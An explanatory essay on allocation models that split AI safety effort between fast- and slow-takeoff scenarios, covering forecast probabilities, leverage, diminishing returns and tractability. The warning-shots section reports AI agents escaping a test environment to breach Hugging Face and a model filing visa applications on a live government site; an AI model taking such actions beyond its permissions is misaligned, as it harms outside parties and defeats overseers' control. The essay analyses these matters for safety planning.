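# How disputed probabilities and tractability estimates change the recommended split of AI safety effort

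## What allocation models are and which inputs are disputed

An allocation model is a formula or simulation that takes estimates about the future and returns a recommended division of effort. In AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, such models address how to divide scarce money and skilled people among kinds of work whose value depends on how AI develops. Nobody knows how it will develop, but funders and researchers have to divide the effort anyway, and they may not be able to wait for better knowledge. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning to that effect from some of the field's pioneers. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects several of the most basic disputes about AI risk to stay open until it is too late to change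 course. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but does not claim that the number is precise.

Many of these disputes concern takeoff, the passage from AI at about human level in AI research to AI far beyond human experts. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or more. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive; CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed as a question about what happens after that. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds the terms in the classic definition ("AGI" and "superintelligence") imprecise and describes the rival views by their effects on the world. On the fast view, AI that can do all AI research makes itself vastly superhuman within months. On the slow view,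 this feedback loop also needs automated physical industry, so it takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, a case that a model with only two scenarios leaves out.

Suppose a field has 100 units of effort to divide between preparing for a fast takeoff and preparing for a slow one. The split is the share of effort that goes to preparing for the fast one. An allocation model calculates the recommended split from the probability of each scenario and the leverage of work in each. Leverage is how much a unit of work done now improves the outcome if that scenario occurs, relative to the other. It depends partly on tractability, which is how much extra work raises the chance of success. Success depends largely on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people.

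Suppose the field gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance and a slow one an 80% chance. The 20% is a point estimate, a single number used for an uncertain input. For a unit of effort aimed at the fast takeoff to have the same expected value as one aimed at the slow takeoff, it must achieve four times as much if its scenario occurs (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, it must achieve nine times as much, and at 50%, the same amount. This is a simple sensitivity analysis, which measures how a model's output changes when its inputs change.

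### The 2014 argument

In August 2014, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked what takeoff speed implies for safety work done today. They called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades.

They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well. Researchers would have time to see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Work done far in advance lacks that knowledge, a problem Ord (2014) calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. More important, in their view, concern would spread through society, perhaps matching or exceeding concern about climate change, and lead to "perhaps hundreds of times" as much work as had been done before. A slow takeoff would also give competitors time to catch up with the leader, so the outcome would depend less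 on a single AI system, though they were unsure whether a world of many competing systems is better overall.

Technical safety researchers should therefore mostly assume a fast takeoff. Little other work will get done in that world, and each unit of effort on a problem achieves less than the one before (diminishing returns), so an extra unit achieves more there. People choosing a broader strategy, however, should not take a fast takeoff as given, since their choices may change how likely it is. Where they have any influence, they should push towards a slow one.

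Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated the difference with AI modelled on the brain. Such a system might be opaque and hard to control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But its opacity might also make it harder for the system to improve itself, and so make a fast takeoff less likely. They concluded that safety researchers should perhaps prefer the brain-like approach. They also worried that publicity warning about self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

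The logic is sound as far as it goes, but every step needs a number, and "hundreds of times" is a guess by analogy with climate change. If the value of an extra unit falls in proportion to the total work on a problem, a 200-fold difference in later work gives the fast scenario a leverage of about 200. The next unit in the invented field should then go to the fast scenario if its probability is above roughly 0.5%, so it makes no difference to that unit whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 10% or 50%. If later work differs only threefold, the break-even probability is 25%, and the unit should go to the fast scenario at 50% but not at 10%.

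Other steps in the argument are just as open to dispute. One is that today's work will still be relevant when the takeoff comes. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises the possibility that AI short of superhuman level changes the world so much that earlier work on institutions and policy no longer applies, which would weaken the case for doing that work now. Success in the fast scenario also has to be achievable, because extra work on a hopeless problem achieves nothing, however few others are working on it. A reader raised a version of this objection under the 2014 post, asking whether the conclusion depends on how optimistic one is about alignment. The reply was that a modest adjustment was reasonable, but no argument about the difficulty of alignment was yet robust enough to support a larger one. The advice to push for a slow takeoff also assumes that someone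 can influence how fast the takeoff is.

A year later, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) quantified a closely related choice, between preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years and preparing for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The model multiplies three ratios: the probability of early arrival relative to late arrival, the relevance of present work to the early case relative to the late one, and the total work the late case will receive relative to the early one. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. For the last ratio, five of them answered 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. With the median answer to each question, an extra unit of work on early AI was about three times as valuable as one on late AI.

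The answers varied too widely for the median to summarise them well. Multiplying the lowest answers together makes a unit of effort on early AI worth about an eighth of a unit on late AI, while multiplying the highest makes it worth about 150 units. No one person may have held either extreme, but Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's might turn a definite preference for early-AI work into a definite preference for late-AI work. In a second version of the model, where work done now attracts more work later, the median answers made a unit on late AI worth about 1.5 times a unit on early AI.

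### Four disputed inputs

Informed people still disagree about the inputs, and four of them matter most for a split between fast and slow takeoff.

One disputed input is the probability of a fast takeoff. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would speed up AI research enough to make roughly a decade of progress in months, using a fixed stock of computing power. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. These figures depend on timing as well as speed, since someone could think such a takeoff unlikely before 2029 and still expect it to be fast when it comes.

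Data cannot settle the point because nobody has yet observed AI research carried out entirely by AI, and the existing data are consistent with more than one answer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading labs from 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. In one specification it could, but the same data gave a different answer when they accounted for the growing scale of state-of-the-art models. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, think the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve those data.

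Leverage is harder still to measure, because it depends on how much safety work other people will do in the future and how useful today's work will be to them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates leverage from probability and counts how good the future would be if AI does not take over as part of leverage. It again compares arrival dates (2027, 2035 and 2045), not takeoff speeds. Two people supplied the estimates, and they describe several of them as "illegible guesses". One put the chance that people with good enough values end up with power after a 2027 arrival at 57%, and the other put it at 16%.

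The chance that alignment succeeds is disputed because the systems that would test it do not exist. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving says that the AI companies' plans might work, but that compelling evidence is missing for the step from human-level to superhuman systems. This estimate affects the recommended split because the chance of success may not rise evenly with effort. Extra effort may help little when either failure or success is nearly certain, and a good deal when the outcome is less certain.

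Another input is warning shots, which are harmful or alarming AI events, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could lead to more safety effort or regulation. Some incidents in 2026 may qualify. In July, news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, describes the "whirlwind" of policy and regulation that followed this and similar incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the incidents also added to calls to slow AI development, which the heads of several leading labs supported. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after which a White House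 task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

So alarming events do produce a response, but a few months of history is too little to tell how large or lasting it will be. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated, so even the count of events is unreliable. The 2014 argument also depends on this input, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected public concern to surge during a slow takeoff. If it surges before any takeoff, some of the extra work will also happen in the fast scenario, and the gap in leverage will shrink.

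Modellers use judgments where they lack measurements, and the better ones admit it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), follows the same example and warns that its numbers "are not estimates". The example's takeoff lasts 18 months, which is hard to class as either fast or slow.

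### Three kinds of output

People who appear to disagree about allocation are sometimes answering different questions. One question is how to divide the whole field's effort, for instance 60 of the 100 units for a fast takeoff and 40 for a slow one. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* addresses this question when it calls for a balanced portfolio across time-frames.

A single donor or researcher usually needs to know the best use of one more unit of effort, given what everybody else is already doing, rather than the best overall split. If the best split puts 60 units on fast takeoff and the field already has 80 there, the next unit belongs on slow takeoff, even though most of the effort should still go to fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model addresses this kind of question, as did a planned Global Priorities Project model of the cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety,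 whose abstract described estimating the inputs as a major part of the work. The answer can also differ from person to person. Forethought finds that experienced people who can start direct work now probably have the most leverage if full automation of AI research comes early, while funders should lean towards scenarios where it comes nearer 2035, because large sums take time to spend well.

A spending schedule sets how much to spend each year and how much to save. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple one with six inputs: starting capital, the return on investment, and a median and a spread for both the date of AGI and the research spending needed to make it safe. It does not include takeoff speed. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more elaborate model, in which a single funder divides money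 each year among research, influence over AI developers, and saving. A spending schedule can set this year's spending at 20% of the capital without specifying how much of that should go to fast-takeoff work.

### Changed recommendations and costly mistakes

A disputed input can reverse a model's recommendation but make little difference to what the field achieves. The invented field, with its 20% chance of a fast takeoff, shows this if we assume for simplicity that returns do not diminish. If leverage in the fast scenario is 3.8, all 100 units should go to the slow one. If it is 4.2, all 100 should go to the fast one. Yet a field that believed 3.8 when the true value was 4.2 would lose only about 5% of what it could have achieved. If the true value were 40, the same belief would make it lose 90%. This loss is called regret, the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice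 for the true inputs would have achieved.

Diminishing returns make the recommended split less sensitive to changes in the inputs, and small errors in the split usually lose little value. At the best split, the last unit of effort on each side adds the same value, so moving a few units from one side to the other gains nearly as much as it loses.

In Cook and Corlouer's results, the size of a change in recommended spending is only loosely connected to how much it improves the outcome. They varied the inputs, many of them one at a time, and the recommended spending rate for the decade ranged from about 5% to about 35% of capital a year. In most cases, though, the best schedule beat a default of spending only the investment returns by just 5–15%. They also compared it with spending a constant 4% a year. When AGI was likely by 2030 and safety was hard, the recommended rate was about 35% a year,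 and following it improved the outcome by 12.3%. With safety at medium difficulty, the recommended rate was lower, about 30%, but the improvement was 39.3%. Even a 5% gain matters, because it would raise a 50% chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, and failure could mean the death of everyone.

Some disagreements about inputs have little effect on the recommendation. Forethought's two estimators differed almost fivefold on how good the future would be after a 2027 arrival without an AI takeover, at 0.21 and 0.044 on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Both still rated a 2035 arrival moderately better than a 2027 one, by 29% and 54%, because the more pessimistic estimator was more pessimistic about both dates. They add, however, that they could have favored 2027 if they had done the same exercise on a different day. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not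 hugely different and that the world needs a workable plan under either one.

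## How probability, leverage and diminishing returns set the split

Because returns diminish, the hypothetical field should usually split its 100 units between the two sides, adding to one only until the next unit would do more good on the other.

Some grantmakers already work this way. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) illustrates the approach of Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, with an imagined choice between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. The funder starts with malaria, where a dollar saves more lives, and continues until the next dollar would save no more lives there than it would if spent on cancer. It may end up funding both, with a malaria programme that is much larger, by an amount that depends on how fast the returns fall.

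### The two-scenario formula

Logarithmic returns are the easiest curve to work with. Every doubling of effort is worth the same, so going from 10 units to 20 helps as much as going from 40 to 80. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff and L the leverage ratio. An L of 3 means that, with equal effort on both sides, one more unit for the fast takeoff does three times as much good if that takeoff happens as one more unit for the slow takeoff does if the slow one happens. With F units on the fast side and S on the slow side, the expected value of the field's work is

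p × L × ln(F) + (1 − p) × ln(S)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A further unit adds pL/F on the fast side and (1 − p)/S on the slow side. These are equal when

F/S = L × p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the weight ratio, w, and the best share for the fast takeoff is w/(1 + w). If p is 20% and L is 3, then w is 3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and the fast takeoff should get 43 of the 100 units. At p = 10% it should get 25, and at p = 50% it should get 75. (All of this assumes two separate piles of work. Research that helps equally in both scenarios needs no split.)

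Probability and leverage affect the split only through w, so a dispute about one can change the split as much as a dispute about the other. Raising p from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff, and therefore w, by nine. Raising L from 1 to 9 has the same effect on w, and at p = 20% it would move the share from 20% to 69%. When L is 1, the share equals the probability.

With logarithmic returns, every possible scenario gets some effort. When L is 3, even a 1% chance of a fast takeoff gets about 3 units. This is partly an artefact of the logarithmic curve, which gives the very first bit of effort infinite value, as a reader points out under *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. The formula is therefore least trustworthy when one side gets almost no effort.

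### When returns fall more slowly

Suppose instead that the value of work grows as effort to the power h, with h between 0 and 1. The closer h is to 1, the more slowly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, doubling the effort on a problem halves the value of the next unit. With h = 0.6 it cuts that value by only about a quarter. Setting the value of the last unit equal on both sides now gives

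F/S = w^(1/(1 − h))

As h approaches 0, this becomes the logarithmic formula. At h = 0.6 the exponent is 2.5, which moves every split further from 50/50. The table shows the best share of effort for the fast takeoff when L is 3.

| Returns | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 25% | 43% | 75% |
| h = 0.3 | 17% | 40% | 83% |
| h = 0.6 | 6% | 33% | 94% |
| h = 0.9 | under 0.1% | 5% | over 99.9% |

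The returns curve therefore affects how much every other dispute changes the split. If one person puts p at 10% and another puts it at 50%, their recommended splits differ by 50 units if returns are logarithmic, 88 units if h is 0.6, and nearly the whole budget if h is 0.9. At p = 25%, w is exactly 1 and the best split is even whatever the value of h. With nearly constant returns, a small change in p around that point moves almost the whole budget from one side to the other.

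*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* offers a concrete way to think about h. Suppose funders rank every possible piece of work by how much good it does per dollar and fund everything above some bar. If doubling the bar halves the amount of work that clears it, returns are logarithmic. If doubling the bar leaves less than a fifth of the work, h is about 0.6. In that case, a lot of work sits just below the bar, and a modest change in p or L is enough to change whether it gets funded.

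Open Philanthropy had to account for diminishing returns when its assets fell by about 40%. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, reasoned that, other things equal, it should cut grants to highly scalable charities by more than 40% and grants for research by less. In their illustration, a bednet charity's first $10 million does 1,100 times as much good per dollar as a benchmark gift, and its next $10 million does 1,000 times as much. For a charity researching new malaria treatments, the multiple falls from 2,000 to 500 because there may not be enough specialists to hire. Fitting a power curve to those numbers gives an h of about 0.93 for bednets and 0.32 for research.

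The numbers are invented, but the research figure is close to a guess made for AI safety. In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, a year's research grows with that year's spending to the power 0.3, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6. For influence over AI developers, the power is 0.2, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Cook, who supplied the values, reports spending at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more. These exponents aren't quite the same as h, because they describe how fast research and influence accumulate, and the chance of success then depends on the accumulated stock through a further curve. Still, if h could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the best share at p = 10% could range from 23% down to 6%.

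### Why returns might be logarithmic

The main argument for logarithmic returns rests on not knowing how hard a problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers one-off problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. It assumes that each problem is solved once total effort reaches a threshold, and that any less effort achieves nothing. Because nobody knows where the threshold is, the chance of having passed it rises gradually with effort.

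How it rises depends on what people believe about the threshold. Someone who really has no idea of the order of magnitude should give roughly equal probability to each tenfold range. Say the threshold lies somewhere between 1 unit and 10,000. That's four tenfold ranges with a 25% chance each, so 10 units of effort give a 25% chance of success and 100 units give 50%. Every doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, wherever it starts. In general, if the plausible range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time the field has spent z is

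ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the next unit adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)), which halves each time z doubles.

Failure so far changes the estimate without changing its shape much. After 100 units without success, half the original probability is gone, so the next unit is twice as likely to succeed as it seemed at the outset. Using a Pareto distribution of difficulty instead, which assumes even less prior knowledge, also makes the chance of success from one more unit proportional to 1/z.

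AI safety may be many problems rather than one, though. Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to whole fields, assuming that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in difficulty adds roughly as many solutions as the last but takes ten times the effort, so returns are again logarithmic. Choosing the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort gives much the same result.

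Logarithmic returns fit less well when a field works on all its problems at once. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. As effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of further work fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. That corresponds to an h of about 0.5, which changes the invented field's shares to 10%, 36% and 90%. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, close to the logarithmic 2. The smaller field departs further from logarithmic returns because it is running out of problems, which Cotton-Barratt doubts many real fields do. AI safety probably isn't running out of problems yet.

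### How well the evidence fits

Some historical evidence supports the law of logarithmic returns. Rescher used the name in *The law of logarithmic returns and its implications* (1997), long before anyone applied it to AI safety. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, then recovered modestly.

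On a logarithmic curve, a hundredfold fall in returns requires a hundredfold rise in cumulative spending. With h = 0.6, it would require a hundred-thousandfold rise, which no drug industry has had. So either returns in drug research fall much faster than h = 0.6 implies, or something else, such as stricter approval rules, made drugs more expensive to develop.

Returns to research are harder to infer from economic growth. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) points out that if growth had kept pace with the 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930, it would have risen from about 2% a year to about 50%, which did not happen. Steady percentage growth from an exponentially growing research workforce looks logarithmic if research output is measured as percentage growth, but fits a power curve if output is measured as income. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways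 to measure returns to research, tried several statistical methods on US productivity, computer chess and other software, and concluded that better statistics cannot fully overcome uncertainty about what to measure and which model to use. The problem is worse in AI safety, which has no agreed measure of output.

The argument from ignorance also weakens once people know something about the problem. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't get one to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. The Global Priorities Project makes a similar exception for problems with a large predictable component.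 If part of the job is certain to take 1,000 units of resources, the first 999 can't finish it.

Returns can also increase for a while, in which case dividing the effort may be a mistake. *Concave and convex altruism* warns that some familiar rules for choosing where to give fail in such cases. A discussion under *Returns functions and funding gaps* suggests that money a charity receives unexpectedly probably has diminishing returns, but that a larger expected budget for the year may have increasing ones. If preparing for a fast takeoff means building an organisation that is useless below 40 units, the invented field should spend at least 40 units on it or none, whatever the logarithmic formula gives.

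Michael Dickens, cited in *Diminishing returns*, argues that work on existential risk shows no detectable diminishing returns. If that means returns don't diminish, h is near 1 and the best split is all or nothing. But with h = 0.6, doubling the field would reduce the value of the next unit of work by only a quarter, which would be hard to notice in a field that can't measure its output.

Others think returns fall faster than logarithmically, though an Open Philanthropy employee disputed this in a comment on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, partly because a portfolio's returns are the sum of returns from many sub-causes. If the value of the next unit of effort were inversely proportional to the square of effort, the odds of the split would be the square root of w, and the invented field's shares would be 37%, 46% and 63%. The dispute over p would then matter even less than with logarithmic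 returns.

Cotton-Barratt conceded in a 2015 appendix that the logarithmic assumption was "doing quite a bit of work". In a later exchange under *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards it for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but thought a power curve might suit the funding of research, since there is always more mediocre research to pay for. A logarithmic curve does seem a fair default for hard technical problems about which little is known, and a power curve seems better for a funder who can always find more projects of nearly the same quality.

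### Why a small donor's answer flips

The best split for a whole field shifts gradually as p changes, but the best use of a small donation switches abruptly. Suppose others in the invented field already spend 30 units on the fast takeoff and 70 on the slow one, and won't change this in response to the donor. With logarithmic returns and L at 3, the donor's next unit adds 3p/30 if spent on the fast takeoff and (1 − p)/70 if spent on the slow one. These amounts are equal when p is 12.5%. The donor should give everything to the slow takeoff if p is lower than that, and everything to the fast one if p is higher. Between p = 10% and p = 15%, the field's best share for the fast takeoff rises from 25% to 35%, while the donor's goes from zero to 100%.

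This holds because a small donor is roughly what a commenter on *Concave and convex altruism* calls a price-taker, someone whose spending is too small to change the returns. Even a fairly large donor can count as small here. At p = 20%, a donor could add up to 22.5 units to the fast side before the field reached its best split of 43%, and should start dividing the money only after that point.

The value of p at which the recommendation flips also depends on the returns curve. It is about 19% with h = 0.6 and 25% with constant returns, which make existing spending irrelevant. So if two donors agree that p is 15% and L is 3, but one believes returns are logarithmic and the other believes h is 0.6, the first should fund only fast-takeoff work and the second only slow-takeoff work.

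Advice to many donors at once needs to be different again. If small donors with 40 units between them all followed the rule at p = 20%, they would bring the fast side to 70 of 140 units, above the best total of 60. They should instead put 30 of their 40 units there, a 75/25 split. The charity evaluator GiveWell faced a similar choice and happened to recommend the same split. Its *Discretionary grant making and implications for donor agency* (2016) explains that it advised donors to give 75% to the Against Malaria Foundation and 25% to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, or else to let GiveWell use the money for the next-highest-priority gaps.

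The 30 and the 70 should include work that others will do later, as in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, which counts everything spent before the solution is needed. If a slow takeoff would attract another 100 units along the way, the probability at which the donor's choice flips drops from 12.5% to about 5.6%. L must then exclude this later work. A leverage of 200 based on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guess about future effort already includes it, so adding the same effort to the 70 would count it twice.

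### What "tractability" has to mean

Oehlsen reports that tractability is typically the hardest criterion to assess when Open Philanthropy explores a new cause, and that many causes end up in a vague middling range. Assessing it is even harder because people use "tractability" for several different quantities, which enter the formula in different places or drop out of it.

One of them is efficiency, or how much useful work a unit of effort produces. Suppose researchers preparing for a fast takeoff get twice as much done per unit. The fast side's returns become ln(2F), which equals ln(2) + ln(F). The ln(2) is the same however the field divides its effort, so the best share stays at 43%. Each unit of effort produces more work, but each piece of work adds less because more has already been done, and with logarithmic returns the two effects cancel exactly.

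A factor that multiplies the value of progress doesn't cancel. If every doubling of effort on the fast side is worth twice as much, L rises from 3 to 6 and the share rises to 60%. The distinction between efficiency and value is less sharp on other curves. With h = 0.6, doubling efficiency raises the share from 33% to 58%, and doubling value raises it to 73%. If returns fall faster than logarithmically, doubling efficiency lowers the share, from 46% to 38% in the square-root case.

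Making a problem ten times harder has the same effect as making work on it ten times less efficient. Suppose the slow-takeoff problem takes between 1 and 10,000 units of effort to solve, and the fast-takeoff problem takes ten times as much, between 10 and 100,000. Under logarithmic returns, the split doesn't change as long as the field's effort falls within both ranges. But if the fast-takeoff problem takes at least 1,000 units and the field has only 100, the field can't solve it and should spend all 100 on the slow takeoff.

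Uncertainty about the difficulty does matter, because each doubling of effort covers a smaller share of a wider range. Cotton-Barratt notes in an appendix that this effect is usually modest. A problem whose difficulty might span six orders of magnitude gets half as much from each doubling as one that spans three. The cancelling also happens only if everyone's work on that side is more efficient, so a donor whose own project is twice as good as the rest of the work should count that advantage in full.

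*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the fraction of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Tractability in this sense multiplies value, so it belongs in L. The post argues that tractability can't vary enormously. If the baseline is 10% per doubling, a problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources to be 10% solved, and most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rare among important, neglected ones.

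One commenter asked whether this argument assumes its conclusion. It largely does, because it takes logarithmic returns for granted. Even if it is right, we would learn little about the split from it, since just a tenfold difference in tractability would move the invented field's share from 43% to either 7% or 88%, depending on the direction.

The post distinguishes this measure from absolute tractability, the fraction of a problem that one more dollar would solve, which also depends on how much others are already spending. If a forecaster says that fast-takeoff work is half as tractable as slow-takeoff work, the field needs to know which quantity the forecaster meant before using the estimate. If the forecaster meant efficiency, the best share for fast-takeoff work remains 43%. If the forecaster meant the fraction solved per doubling, w halves and the share falls to 27%. If the forecaster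 meant the fraction solved by one more unit today, with 30 units already on fast takeoff and 70 on slow takeoff, the share is only 14%. A unit should solve more on the less crowded side, so if it solves only half as much, a doubling there must solve only about a fifth as much.

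## The probability of a fast takeoff

Estimates published between August 2025 and November 2026 run from about 20% to 65%. Putting them directly into the formula with L at 3 would give the fast takeoff between 43 and 85 of the invented field's 100 units. Part of this spread isn't disagreement, because hardly any two of the estimates refer to the same event.

### What the estimates refer to

A few of the probabilities concern how long a takeoff lasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the time from an automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, beats the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional. Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, used his judgment to adjust its output and get the probabilities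 below.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates how much progress would happen in one year once AI has taken over AI research. In the full paper, a year of progress at the recent pace is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency.

Other sources estimate dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives estimates for the full automation of AI research, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports the odds that Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave for a more alarming event.

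| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | August 2025 | Over 3 years of progress in under 1 year, after AI automates AI research | about 60% |
| Forethought | August 2025 | Over 10 years of progress in under 1 year, on the same condition | about 20% |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 30% |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence in under 3 years | 60% |
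| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | just under 30% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that outperforms top experts before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Christiano, in Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | about 33% |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |
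| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | The same | over 50% |

In the running example, p is the chance that the takeoff is fast, whenever it comes. A forecast that AI will outperform every expert before 2028 doesn't give us p, because AI could get there by a sudden jump or by a climb that began years earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people mean when they talk about timelines, from the development of a particular capability to the death of everyone. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas Lifland and colleagues think it likely. By the end of 2027 one of these forecasts will look better, but we may still not know how long a takeoff lasts.

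Erdil's 20% has a deadline too, which makes it a lower bound on p. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so most of the takeoffs in that forecast come after 2029, and some of those could also be fast. If a quarter of them are, p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, and the fast side should get 67 units instead of 43. If half of them are, p is 60% and the share is 82. (Both sums assume that a takeoff happens eventually.)

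Forethought's figures are conditional on AI research being automated, so they need the opposite correction before we can compare them with Erdil's. Multiplying Forethought's 60% by Redwood's estimate of just under 30% for automation by the end of 2028 gives about an 18% chance of an explosion following automation by that date. That is close to Erdil's 20%, but his figure is for a much bigger explosion, with a decade of progress in months. For more than ten years of progress in one year, the product is only about 6%. Erdil, the sceptic in that debate, therefore seems to give the dramatic version a higher chance than these two sources do together. The product is rough, since an explosion may be likelier if automation comes early, and the two forecasts date from different times. Still, the 60% and 20% figures shouldn't be read as a threefold disagreement.

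Forethought's figures also count only progress from software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat software as one of three feedback loops, along with chip design and chip production. The two chip loops are slower, but they could still produce a takeoff of a year or two if the software explosion falls short.

Surveys don't help much with p. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development,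 but people can hold that policy view whatever they think about takeoff speed.

It is also unclear whose forecasts deserve the most trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. I expect this record to be more relevant to arrival dates than to takeoff length, since no one has yet scored a takeoff forecast.

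### Why forecasts of takeoff length differ

Lifland's numbers depend heavily on whether AI keeps getting better at research faster than research gets harder. The December 2025 model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If AI's speed-up of research takes three months to double the first time, five doublings take about 8 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and about 22 months when each takes 1.2 times as long.

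The group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, used a b of about 0.7. The median in the December model is 1.2, but the uncertainty is large, and b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. These values of b leave out growth in computing power and improvements in coding, which make the model's takeoffs faster than b alone would suggest.

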